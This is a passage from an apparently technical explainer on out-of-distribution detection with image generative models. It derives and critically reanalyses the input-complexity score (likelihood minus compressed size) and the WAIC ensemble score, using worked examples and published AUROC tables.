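Serrà and colleagues assume that the model and the compressor are equally probable before seeing the image. The last term is then zero, and a positive S favours the compressor. This assumption does little harm, even though few systems receive foreign images half the time. If one image in a thousand were foreign, the last term would be about −10 bits, which moves the threshold by only 0.003 bits per dimension. Theis and colleagues make a similar point about mixing two models. A factor of 100 in probability amounts to 4.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm), while the log-likelihoods of different models for a CIFAR-10 image can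 differ by thousands.

A more serious assumption is that every image comes from either M₀ or M. Photographs of house numbers come from neither, and a model trained on other photographs may well compress them better than a general-purpose file format does. If so, S is negative for house numbers too, and the zero threshold accepts them even when their scores are clearly higher than those of in-distribution images.

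Large positive scores, by contrast, are strong evidence against the model, whichever compressor one uses. Suppose that images come from the model's distribution p. The average of p₀(x)/p(x) over them is the sum of p(x) · p₀(x)/p(x), which reduces to the sum of p₀(x) and so is at most 1. The ratio is non-negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 2ᵏ with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. An image drawn from the model therefore has less than one chance in a thousand of needing at least 10 more bits under the model than under the compressor. Real in-distribution images are not samples from the model, so the bound is reliable for them only to the extent that the model fits their distribution. It also limits only false alarms, not how many out-of-distribution images go undetected.

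Serrà and colleagues suggest four ways to use the score, S, in practice. Operators can rank a batch of new images and inspect those with the highest scores. They can also set the threshold at zero, as in the Bayesian reading, and treat larger absolute values as stronger evidence. A third option is to compute S for the whole training set and set the threshold at a chosen quantile, such as the 99th percentile for a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. (Held-out images would be safer, because an overfitted model encodes its training images in fewer bits than new ones, so the threshold would be too low.) Finally, developers who have examples of out-of-distribution images can pick the threshold that gives the desired error rate on them. In their own experiments, Serrà and colleagues set no threshold and report AUROC.

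### Why the entropy cancels

The split of the model's mean code length into entropy and misfit, H(q) + KL(q‖p), applies to the compressor as well, whose mean code length is H(q) + KL(q‖p₀). Subtracting gives the mean score, here in bits per image:

mean of d · S = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p₀)

The input-complexity score removes the entropy term, which is the part of the likelihood that favours simple sources regardless of how well the model fits them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem made this argument for likelihood ratios in general and gave PNG compression as one example of a reference model. They point out that the typical-set test does not correct for the entropy of the incoming data.

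Checking the cancellation directly requires knowing the images' entropy. The entropy of photographs is unknown, but Serrà and colleagues also used two synthetic datasets whose entropies can be calculated from how the images were made. In the noise images, every value is uniformly random over 256 levels, so the entropy is exactly 8 bits per dimension. Each constant-colour image has three random values, so its entropy is 24 bits, or 0.008 bits per dimension. The table compares these entropies with the code lengths from the PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10.

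| Synthetic images | Model's code length | Entropy | Model's misfit, KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.22 | 8.00 | 0.22 |
| Constant colour | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The two datasets are at opposite extremes of likelihood, but the model fits them about equally badly, wasting roughly 700 bits per image on each. Almost all of the difference in likelihood came from the difference in the datasets' entropy.

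The second divergence, KL(q‖p₀), is the price of the correction. It measures how badly the compressor suits the source, and it enters with a minus sign, so a source that the compressor handles poorly looks more familiar than it should. Let t be the training source and q a foreign one. On average, S ranks them correctly when

KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p₀) > KL(t‖p) − KL(t‖p₀)

Rearranging the terms gives

KL(t‖p₀) − KL(t‖p) > KL(q‖p₀) − KL(q‖p)

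Each side is now the compressor's mean code length minus the model's, or the mean number of bits the model saves over the compressor. The correction therefore succeeds when the model saves more bits on in-distribution images than on foreign ones. A developer can measure the in-distribution saving before deployment, but the other saving depends on foreign images that nobody has seen yet.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a stricter version. They ask that the model fit the training source well, and that the compressor suit the foreign source at least about as well as it suits the training source. Those two requirements are enough to meet the condition above, but they aren't necessary. A compressor may be worse on foreign images without causing an error, as long as the model's own misfit there is larger by more than that difference. (All of this concerns averages. As with raw likelihood, a high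 AUROC also requires that the scores within each group not vary too widely.)

Grünwald and Vitányi show that for any source with a computable distribution q, the average Kolmogorov complexity of its outputs is at least H(q) and exceeds it by at most the complexity of q plus a constant. If |C(x)| were the Kolmogorov complexity of x, as it would be for an ideal compressor, the compressor's divergence would therefore be small for every source with a short description, and the score would come close to measuring KL(q‖p) alone. PNG has no such guarantee, so its divergence may be small for flat images and large for photographs, or larger for one kind of photograph than for another.

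Serrà and colleagues tentatively conclude that larger generative models and better compressors would make S more reliable. The success condition supports this only in part. A better compressor helps if it saves more additional bits on foreign images than on in-distribution ones, and hurts if it saves fewer. Schirrmeister and colleagues found a harmful case when they scored images with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced the compressor with a PixelCNN++ trained on a broad collection of photographs. The PixelCNN++ needed far fewer bits than Glow for CIFAR-10 images, but its advantage was smaller on SVHN, and the AUROC on SVHN was only 0.166. A Glow trained on the same broad collection, which had the same strengths and weaknesses as the model being tested, worked much better as a replacement for the compressor.

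Removing the entropy also removes the bias in cases where it helped detection. A model trained on house numbers assigns low likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs partly because their entropy is high. After the correction, only the difference between the model's misfit and the compressor's remains, which may be a weaker signal.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe five images as seen by a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, and by PNG.

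| Image | Source | Model's code length | PNG size L | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | In-distribution | 3.4 | 5.6 | −2.2 |
| Aeroplane in a clear sky | In-distribution | 1.6 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Flat grey square | OOD | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Random noise | OOD | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Grainy black-and-white portrait | OOD | 2.6 | 5.4 | −2.8 |

The model's code for the grey square is the shortest of all, so Bishop's rule would accept it first. PNG encodes the square in even fewer bits because it compresses long runs of identical values very efficiently, while the model uses some bits at every pixel because it leaves some probability for the start of an object such as an animal or a wheel. The square's score is therefore positive. The noise also scores above zero. Neither code can shorten it, but PNG can store the values as they are, whereas the model gives abrupt changes between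 pixels low probability and so needs many bits to encode them. The model encodes the dog in 2.2 fewer bits per dimension than PNG, or about 6,800 fewer over the whole image, so the dog's score is negative. Serrà and colleagues had these three cases in mind when they described S as a form of Occam's razor, and it treats all three correctly.

The score fails on the portrait, whose three colour channels are copies of one another. PNG predicts each channel only from neighbouring values in the same channel, so it encodes the film grain three times. The model has learned that the colours in a photograph usually rise and fall together, so it needs little more than the bits for one copy of the grain. It uses 2.8 fewer bits per dimension than PNG, a larger saving than on the dog, and the portrait gets the lowest score in the table. The portrait resembles the training data only in being a photograph,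 and the saving comes from a general property of images that the model exploits and PNG does not.

Another difficulty is that S(x) can never fall below −L(x), because a code length cannot be negative. Even if a model predicted the aeroplane perfectly, the aeroplane's score could not be lower than −2.4, which is still above the portrait's −2.8. Plain images compress to few bits, so their scores cannot fall far below zero, and they tend to be rated more out-of-distribution than busy images even when they come from the training source. Subtracting the compressed size can therefore reverse the complexity bias instead of removing it.

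In this small example, the correction raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.67. Of the six pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image, raw code length ranks three correctly and S ranks four. S corrects both of the grey square's pairs but misranks one of the portrait's two, which raw code length ranked correctly. With more portraits and fewer squares, the correction would lower the AUROC.

### Units, densities and image sizes

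S is a small difference between two larger numbers from separate pieces of software, which makes it easy to compute wrongly.

Most machine-learning libraries return log-likelihoods in nats, and file sizes come in bytes, so both need to be converted to bits. One nat is 1.443 bits. Papers also differ in their units: *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports MNIST results in nats per image and CIFAR-10 results in bits per dimension. If the log-likelihood is left in nats, only the model's term shrinks. Apart from a change of scale, this is the same as subtracting 1.443 times the complexity estimate. In the example above, the noise's score would drop from 4.0 to 0.3, level with the grey square.

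Flows are harder to compare with a compressor, because a flow produces a density and a compressor produces a code length. Pixel values are whole numbers, and a continuous model could reach unlimited density by placing ever narrower spikes on them, as Theis and colleagues point out. The usual remedy is dequantisation, which adds a random amount u between 0 and 1 to each value during training. Integrating the flow's density p over the unit cube that the noise fills then gives a proper probability, Q(x), for the whole-number image x. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log p(x + u) over the noise is at most log Q(x). *Flow++* (2019) gives the derivation and notes that this upper bound keeps the model from collapsing onto the spikes.

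With uniform noise, a flow's bits per dimension are in the same units as a file size, and *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* treats continuous and discrete results as directly comparable. But the flow's bits per dimension slightly overstate the code length that Q would achieve, and *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) warns that this gap puts continuous models at a disadvantage against discrete ones. The gap also makes a flow's S scores somewhat too high. If it were equal for all images, it would affect only the zero threshold, but nothing guarantees that it is equal.

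Some researchers leave the noise out at test time. Schirrmeister and colleagues instead add half a quantization step to every value, because this detected out-of-distribution images slightly better in preliminary experiments. This gives the density at the centre of the cube, which no longer bounds any code length. The score can still rank images well, but a positive S no longer strictly means that the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the model.

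The scale of the pixel values also matters. A flow that receives values between 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 256 assigns a density 256 times higher in every dimension, which lowers its bits per dimension by 8 and therefore lowers S. The shift is the same for every image, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a threshold of zero is no longer meaningful. The compressor should receive the ordinary 8-bit image. When Bomatter and colleagues recomputed S for flow matching models, they measured the PNG sizes of images that had not been normalised by channel mean and standard deviation.

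The input-complexity score uses each image's compressed size after resizing, because resizing changes how many bits per dimension the image needs. Shrinking a photograph packs its detail into fewer pixels and raises the bits per dimension, while enlarging one blurs it and lowers them. If the compressor worked on a face at its original 178×218 pixels and the model on a 32×32 copy, the score would subtract the compressed size of one image from the negative log-likelihood of a different one.

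Resizing can distort the test even when the model and the compressor receive the same array. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvin Heng, Alexandre Thiery and Harold Soh, who used a diffusion model to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA. The AUROC was 0.502, close to chance, when they shrank the faces to match the smaller CIFAR-10 images, but 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images instead, because enlarging blurred them.

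## How well did the input-complexity score work in its first tests?

Serrà and colleagues tested the score on a Glow and a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, and on another pair trained on FashionMNIST. Each model took some hours to train on a single graphics card. They computed S with PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, and used twelve image datasets. These included the collections used in earlier studies, traffic signs, and their own synthetic noise and constant colours. They also included CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 categories), FaceScrub (the faces of 530 people) and Omniglot (1,623 kinds of handwritten character).

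The table gives their main results. The models were trained on CIFAR-10, and the compressor was FLIF. "Raw" means the OOD score is the negative log-likelihood.

| Test images | Glow, raw | PixelCNN++, raw | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Omniglot | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 0.013 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
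| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| FaceScrub | 0.646 | 0.643 | 0.859 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.716 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10's own test images | 0.564 | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes every reversed ranking and leaves the AUROC for noise at 1.000. It also helps with faces and traffic signs, where raw likelihood was only a little better than guessing. It helps least with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Serrà and colleagues point out that these two datasets share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so they are not entirely out-of-distribution, and a low AUROC on them is partly appropriate. The typicality test also has difficulty with CIFAR-100. When Nalisnick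 and colleagues applied it to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each batch.

According to Serrà and colleagues, S beats raw likelihood in every combination they studied except TinyImageNet with PixelCNN++ and FLIF. Their appendix contains a second exception on CIFAR-100, where S with PixelCNN++ and JPEG2000 scores 0.514, against 0.526 for raw likelihood. Both shortfalls are small. A larger gap in the evidence is that they trained no model on SVHN, so these tests don't show whether S preserves the high AUROC that raw likelihood achieves on SVHN→CIFAR-10.

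### Training images as the reference

The last row of the table is a control. CIFAR-10's test images come from the same source as its training images, so a sound detector should score 0.5 on them. S comes close under PixelCNN++ but gives 0.618 under Glow. This is because the in-distribution scores in every row come from training images, which Glow evidently encodes in fewer bits than new ones. Glow's AUROCs therefore partly measure whether an image was in the training set. This advantage disappears in practical use, where every in-distribution image is new.

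S separates training images from test images better than raw likelihood does (0.618 against 0.564). Compressed sizes should be distributed the same way in both groups, so subtracting them doesn't change the average gap between the groups, but it removes much of the image-to-image variation that had obscured the gap.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Replacing the training images with held-out ones then changes a Glow AUROC from A to

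Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(0.618))

and the same formula with 0.514 applies to PixelCNN++.

| Test images | Glow, published | Glow, estimate | PixelCNN++, published | PixelCNN++, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.950 | 0.91 | 0.929 | 0.92 |
| Traffic signs | 0.931 | 0.88 | 0.870 | 0.86 |
| CelebA | 0.863 | 0.79 | 0.776 | 0.77 |
| FaceScrub | 0.859 | 0.78 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.736 | 0.63 | 0.535 | 0.52 |
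| TinyImageNet | 0.716 | 0.61 | 0.589 | 0.58 |

Real scores won't follow equal bell curves exactly, so the second decimal isn't very reliable. Still, the improvement on SVHN remains clear, while the Glow result on CIFAR-100 falls almost halfway to chance. Most of Glow's apparent lead over PixelCNN++ also disappears, except on CIFAR-100.

### Comparison with simpler scores

S has to be better than its ingredients to be worth computing. On SVHN this is less clear than the jump from 0.083 to 0.950 suggests. Compressed size alone has an AUROC of 0.077 there, so a detector that did the opposite and flagged whatever compresses best would score 0.923. It would need no generative model at all. The two-sided likelihood test, which flags likelihoods that are unusually high or low, already gets 0.845 under Glow and 0.832 under PixelCNN++. So most of the improvement on SVHN is available to anyone who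 suspects that foreign images may be too simple. (Flagging compressible images would be a bad general policy, since its AUROC on noise would be zero.)

The faces are better evidence. On FaceScrub with Glow, compressed size alone gives 0.452, the two-sided test 0.472 and raw likelihood 0.646. None of these would be much use as a detector, even reversed. S, the difference between the two code lengths, reaches 0.859. It is also the only one of the four scores that separates CelebA and the traffic signs well from CIFAR-10.

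Serrà and colleagues also compare S with published results for other methods. Among methods based on generative models, only WAIC beats S in their comparison, and it does so twice. But their entries for the typicality test are misleading. They list AUROCs of 0.14 on FashionMNIST→MNIST and 0.42 on CIFAR-10→SVHN, both worse than guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues reported these numbers as the fractions of two-image batches that the test flagged, at thresholds that flagged only 1 or 2 per cent of in-distribution batches. With ten images per batch, the test flagged every batch of MNIST and SVHN. The 0.845 that Serrà and colleagues measured themselves for single images is a fairer figure for the two-sided approach.

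The closest competing method is also a likelihood ratio. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a second PixelCNN++ as the reference model, using copies of the training images with a random share of the pixel values replaced. This corruption is meant to destroy the objects but keep the background statistics, so that the background's contribution cancels in the ratio.

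| Trained on → tested on | Raw likelihood, Ren and colleagues | Their ratio | S with PixelCNN++ and FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.929 |

Serrà and colleagues report 0.997 and 0.912 for the rival ratio, slightly different from the figures in its published paper. The two methods score about the same on SVHN, and the ratio does somewhat better on MNIST. Ren and colleagues scored held-out images, which is the stricter test. They also averaged ten training runs and report a standard error of 0.032 on the SVHN result, whereas Serrà and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs. A lead of one or two hundredths is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

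S is more convenient, though, because it needs no second network. To train theirs, Ren and colleagues have to choose a corruption rate and, optionally, the strength of a penalty on the network's weights. They tuned these settings on OOD images from other datasets, using NotMNIST for the clothing model and greyscale CIFAR-10 for the photograph model.

### The choice of compressor

The choice of compressor can completely change the result. The table lists the seven dataset pairs where at least one compressor leaves clear room for improvement.

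| Trained on → tested on | Glow, PNG | Glow, JPEG2000 | Glow, FLIF | PixelCNN++, PNG | PixelCNN++, JPEG2000 | PixelCNN++, FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.514 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 | 0.756 | 0.640 | 0.776 |
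| CIFAR-10 → FaceScrub | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.859 | 0.710 | 0.704 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 | 0.657 | 0.735 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 → traffic signs | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.870 |

On FashionMNIST→MNIST, the same Glow detects MNIST almost perfectly with FLIF but does no better than chance with JPEG2000 (AUROC 0.493). The model saves about as many bits over JPEG2000 on digits as on clothes, although it was trained on no digits. JPEG2000 is presumably inefficient on small, sharp-edged digits, which would make the model's code for them look better than it is.

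With Glow, however, JPEG2000 gives the best AUROC on four of the six CIFAR-10 pairs, including SVHN. PNG would be the obvious default because every image library includes it, but it is by far the weakest of the three on SVHN.

Serrà and colleagues report no large differences between compressors or models apart from "a few isolated cases", and a slight tendency for better compressors to give better AUROCs. The first claim holds across all their results taken together, because most pairs outside the table score at or near 1.000 whatever the compressor. Among the seven pairs in the table, the AUROCs of the best and worst compressors differ by more than 0.1 in five cases under Glow and four under PixelCNN++. On the second claim, the average AUROC over the six CIFAR-10 pairs under Glow is 0.78 for PNG and 0.84 for both JPEG2000 and FLIF. Under PixelCNN++, all three averages fall between 0.73 and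 0.75.

The compressor that produces the smallest files isn't always the best one for detection. On TinyImageNet, JPEG2000 gives an AUROC of 0.875 under Glow, while FLIF, which produces smaller files, gives 0.716. This matters for the variant L′, which keeps the smallest file and so would nearly always use FLIF.

Against the ten datasets other than MNIST, every combination of FashionMNIST model and compressor scores at least 0.997. Serrà and colleagues assume that FashionMNIST is an easier density to learn, but the way the images are encoded may also explain the scores. Greyscale images enter the model as three identical channels, so these models had only ever seen images whose channels agree. Nine of the ten datasets contain colour images, whose channels differ. Only MNIST and Omniglot test whether the models can tell one kind of greyscale image from another.

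### Do larger models help?

Serrà and colleagues conclude that larger generative models tend to make S more reliable. They base this on three Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, with PNG as the compressor. On SVHN, the AUROC was 0.765 for the model with two blocks of 16 invertible steps, 0.783 for the one with three blocks of 16, and 0.950 for the one with three blocks of 32.

The jump is probably a labelling mistake. Every figure for the largest model in that table matches the FLIF figure in the main results to the third decimal. Serrà and colleagues also compare compressors directly, and there the same Glow model has quite different figures for PNG. The last column below uses those PNG figures instead of the printed ones.

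| Test images | 2 × 16 | 3 × 16 | 3 × 32, as printed | 3 × 32, PNG figures from the compressor comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.950 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.641 | 0.685 | 0.736 | 0.683 |
| CelebA | 0.741 | 0.794 | 0.863 | 0.794 |
| FaceScrub | 0.697 | 0.755 | 0.859 | 0.750 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.664 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| Traffic signs | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.931 | 0.953 |

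When the compressor is the same, doubling the number of steps per block changes no figure by more than 0.005, and five of the six figures fall or stay the same. Adding a third block still gives a gain, ranging from about 0.01 on traffic signs to 0.06 on FaceScrub. The rest of the apparent benefit of a larger model would come from switching from PNG to FLIF.

This is an inference from the printed numbers. Instead, the PNG and FLIF headings could be swapped in the compressor comparison and the main results mislabelled as well. That seems less likely, because Serrà and colleagues write that better compressors did slightly better, and a swap would make FLIF worse than PNG on most of the difficult pairs.

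The table that compares S with compressed size and the two-sided test has the same problem. Its caption also lists PNG as the compressor, but its S columns contain the FLIF figures for both Glow and PixelCNN++. If S with PNG really scores 0.787 on SVHN, it does worse there than the two-sided test, which scores 0.845 and needs no compressor. On faces, S with PNG still does clearly better. It is also unclear which compressor produced the column for compressed size alone.

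Comparing the two architectures does not support the idea that a better density model makes a better detector. PixelCNN++ has the better published fit to CIFAR-10 (2.92 bits per dimension against Glow's 3.35), and Serrà and colleagues say that their models match the published likelihoods. Yet in the eighteen comparisons on the six CIFAR-10 pairs, PixelCNN++ never beats Glow and ties with it once. Glow's advantage comes partly from being scored on its training images.

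The average likelihood that Serrà and colleagues print for CIFAR-10 test images under PixelCNN++ corresponds to 2.21 bits per dimension, far better than the published 2.92. The printed averages may be in nats, in which case 2.21 becomes 3.19 bits. The model would then need about 11.9 bits per dimension to encode random noise, not 8.22, and its misfit on noise would be 3.9 bits rather than the 0.22 calculated earlier, much worse than its misfit on constant colours. It isn't clear from the printed results whether the same units went into S. If they did, the score subtracted too much complexity, and the AUROCs are for a slightly different formula.

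### Is the score parameter-free?

Serrà and colleagues call S "parameter-free" in their abstract, but in their conclusion they write more carefully that it has no hyperparameters besides the generative model and the compression algorithm. The narrower claim is correct, since interpreting S as a likelihood ratio fixes even the weight on L(x) at one. This is an advantage over methods that need sample outliers to set a corruption rate.

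But the choice among the three compressors is a hyperparameter, and choosing JPEG2000 makes a nearly perfect detector of digits useless. A developer needs example outliers to choose by AUROC, and those examples might mislead. Someone who tuned on SVHN would pick JPEG2000 and then fail to detect MNIST with a model trained on clothing images. The most defensible rule is to use whichever compressor makes the smallest files on the training data, because a developer can apply it before seeing any outliers. In these tests the rule would usually select FLIF, which never fails as badly as JPEG2000 does on digits, though FLIF with PixelCNN++ does worse on TinyImageNet than no correction.

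Serrà and colleagues left the cases where models and compressors disagree for future work, and called for a more thorough analysis of whether larger models and better compressors help. They also suggested combining S with ensembles, by averaging several models to estimate the likelihood better and several compressors to estimate the complexity better, but did not try it.

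## What is WAIC, and why might it flag simple images?

The input-complexity score takes the trained model's likelihood as given and corrects it with a second code. WAIC addresses the possibility that the likelihood itself is unreliable. A network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles hasn't been trained on house numbers, so the likelihood it gives them may depend partly on the particular training run, and a second run might give a noticeably different value. Choi and colleagues therefore train several networks and penalise any image whose likelihood varies between them. They use this variation to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right.

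The WAIC formula comes from a criterion in Bayesian statistics for choosing between models. It was not designed to judge single inputs, and most of its mathematical justification does not apply to that use.

### The original criterion

A Bayesian model uses a probability distribution over its parameters θ instead of a single value. This distribution, called the posterior, gives more weight to values that explain the training data well. The model's prediction for a data point x is the average of p(x|θ) over the posterior, written E_θ[p(x|θ)].

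To compare two such models, a statistician wants to know how much log-probability each will give to new data. The training data give too rosy an answer, because the posterior has already adapted to them. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this by removing one training point, refitting the model, scoring the removed point, and repeating the process for all n points, which is slow. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, analyses a correction that needs only one fit:

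WAIC = Σ log E_θ[p(xᵢ|θ)] − Σ Var_θ[log p(xᵢ|θ)]

Both sums run over the training points. The first measures how well the model fits them, and the second adds up how much each point's log-likelihood varies across the posterior.

The variance appears because of what happens to the posterior when a point is left out. Write ℓ for log p(xᵢ|θ), which changes with θ. Removing xᵢ from the training data divides the posterior weight of each θ by p(xᵢ|θ), and the log-density of the removed point then works out as −log E_θ[e^(−ℓ)]. Expanding this and the ordinary fit gives

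- fit with xᵢ included: log E_θ[e^ℓ] = mean(ℓ) + ½ Var(ℓ) + …
- prediction with xᵢ left out: −log E_θ[e^(−ℓ)] = mean(ℓ) − ½ Var(ℓ) + …

Subtracting Var(ℓ) from the first gives the second. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) shows that the third-order terms also match but the higher ones do not, so the approximation is good when ℓ varies little.

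Watanabe calls the formula the widely applicable information criterion. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, call it the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, which has the same initials. The second name refers to Hirotugu Akaike's rule from 1973, which takes the log-likelihood of the best-fitting parameters and subtracts the number of parameters. In WAIC the sum of variances plays the part of that number. (Papers also differ in sign and scale. Watanabe's version is a loss per data point, so lower is better, and Gelman and colleagues multiply by −2.)

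Gelman and colleagues illustrate the connection with n measurements from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. The model has one parameter, so Akaike's rule subtracts 1. The posterior for the mean is a bell curve with variance 1/n around the sample average. Under this posterior, the log-likelihood of a measurement at distance a from that average has variance a²/n + 1/(2n²), and these variances add up to about 1 over the whole sample.

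WAIC is called "widely applicable" because it also works for models in which different parameter values give the same distribution. Neural networks are such models, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function, and Akaike's rule is unreliable for them. Watanabe shows that, under some technical assumptions, the average of WAIC over possible training sets differs from the model's average performance on new data by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/n.

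His experiment uses a very small network, with three hidden units and 18 parameters, and a hundred training sets of 200 samples each. For every training set, he approximated the posterior with 2,000 parameter settings. Measured relative to the best achievable loss, the average error was −0.051 nats per sample on the training data and 0.026 on new data. WAIC's average estimate of the error on new data was 0.028. The guarantee covers only this average. Across the hundred training sets, WAIC and the true error had a correlation of −0.87, so the model tended to predict new data worse than usual after training on the sets where WAIC was lowest.

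### From judging a model to judging an image

Choi and colleagues score a single image x with

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

where lower values mean that the image is more likely to be out-of-distribution. This looks like one term of the original sum, but it differs in three respects.

In the original criterion, subtracting the variance corrects for scoring the model on the same points it was trained on. A new image had no influence on the training, so its log-likelihood is not inflated in this way, and the original reasoning gives no grounds for subtracting anything. Choi and colleagues keep the variance because it penalises inputs whose likelihood is sensitive to the particular parameters. This is a sensible heuristic, but Watanabe's theorem does not support it.

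Choi and colleagues use five separately trained networks as samples from the posterior. Each is trained on the full training set, starting from different random weights. They cite earlier work that treats stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, as a rough way of sampling from a posterior. Watanabe warns that his results may fail if the posterior is not approximated precisely, and he used 2,000 samples for 18 parameters. Five samples cannot approximate the posterior of a network the size of Glow with nearly that precision.

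The last change replaces the log of the mean likelihood with the mean of the log-likelihoods. In Watanabe's terms, the score uses the Gibbs loss instead of the Bayes loss. Choi and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that the gap between training and test performance is asymptotically the same for both. By the expansion above, the original form is approximately the mean log-likelihood minus half the variance when the variance is small. The Gibbs form subtracts the full variance, so it penalises disagreement about twice as heavily. For images the choice hardly matters. If five log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 20 nats, the largest likelihood dominates the average, and the log of the mean exceeds the mean of the logs by only about 20 nats, compared with a variance penalty of 400.

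The guarantee would not hold even with a perfect posterior, because Watanabe assumes that training and test points come from the same distribution, and OOD detectors are meant to find points that come from a different one. Large variances are also a problem. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found the correction unreliable once the variance for any single data point exceeded 0.4. In Watanabe's experiment, the variance averaged about 0.08 nats² per sample. An image has thousands of values, and its log-likelihood can easily vary by tens of nats between networks, so the variance can be in the hundreds or thousands.

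### How much disagreement does it take?

Nothing in the WAIC score measures complexity. A flat grey square and a photograph of a forest get the same treatment, and simple images fall in the ranking only if the networks disagree about them enough. An OOD image ranks below an in-distribution image when

Var(OOD) − Var(in) > mean(OOD) − mean(in)

where the means and variances are those of the log-likelihood over the ensemble. The right-hand side is the advantage that raw likelihood gives the OOD image.

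Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a mean log-likelihood of −7,100 nats and a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 nats), so its WAIC score is −7,100 − 400 = −7,500. Suppose also that an SVHN image has a mean of −4,600 nats. These means are invented, but they correspond to about 3.3 and 2.2 bits per dimension, which is realistic for Glow. The SVHN image scores lower than the CIFAR-10 image only if its variance exceeds 2,900, a standard deviation of about 54 nats.

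WAIC can flag the SVHN image even when the networks disagree only slightly. Suppose the five networks give it log-likelihoods of −4,530, −4,560, −4,600, −4,640 and −4,670. The code lengths range only from 2.13 to 2.19 bits per dimension, but the variance is 3,250, so WAIC correctly flags the image. The margin is thin, because dividing by five instead of four when computing the variance would give 2,600, and the image would then pass as familiar, even if the CIFAR-10 image's variance were computed the same way.

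With so few networks, the variance also depends on chance. If the log-likelihoods that different training runs give to this image follow a bell curve with a true variance of 4,000, a random set of five will show a variance below 2,900 more than 40 per cent of the time. If the true variance is only 2,000, a set of five will show a variance above 2,900 about 21 per cent of the time. Testing on thousands of images does not average this out, because the same five networks score all of them. One network that gives unusual likelihoods to house numbers can raise the variance across the whole SVHN set.

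The simplest images are the hardest for WAIC to flag. The uniform grey image that Nalisnick and colleagues tested took only about 1,250 nats to encode. To rank below the same CIFAR-10 image, it would need a variance above 6,200, or a standard deviation of about 79 nats. That is 6 per cent of its code length, compared with about 1 per cent for the house number. So the models' scores must vary more as the image gets plainer, although a plainer image contains less that could make them vary.

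For noise and other busy images, raw likelihood already gives the right ranking, and the right-hand side of the condition is negative, so WAIC flags these images even if all the networks assign the same likelihood to each one. The variance worsens the ranking only where the networks' likelihoods vary more for familiar images than for foreign ones. WAIC is safer in this respect than subtracting a compressed size, which misranked the invented black-and-white portrait.

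Evidence about how much separately trained networks differ is mixed. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow models trained on entirely different datasets rank images almost identically, so five models trained on the same data presumably agree even more closely. But models that rank images similarly can still differ by 1 per cent in log-likelihood, and differences of that size affect the WAIC score.

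### Units change the ranking

If the log-likelihoods are in nats, WAIC subtracts a variance in nats squared from a mean in nats. Dividing every log-likelihood by a constant c divides the mean by c but the variance by c², so the variance shrinks by a factor of c relative to the mean.

To convert a 32×32 colour image from nats to bits per dimension, one divides by 3,072 × ln 2, or about 2,129. The sign stays negative, so that higher still means more likely. An SVHN image with a standard deviation of 60 nats shows the effect:

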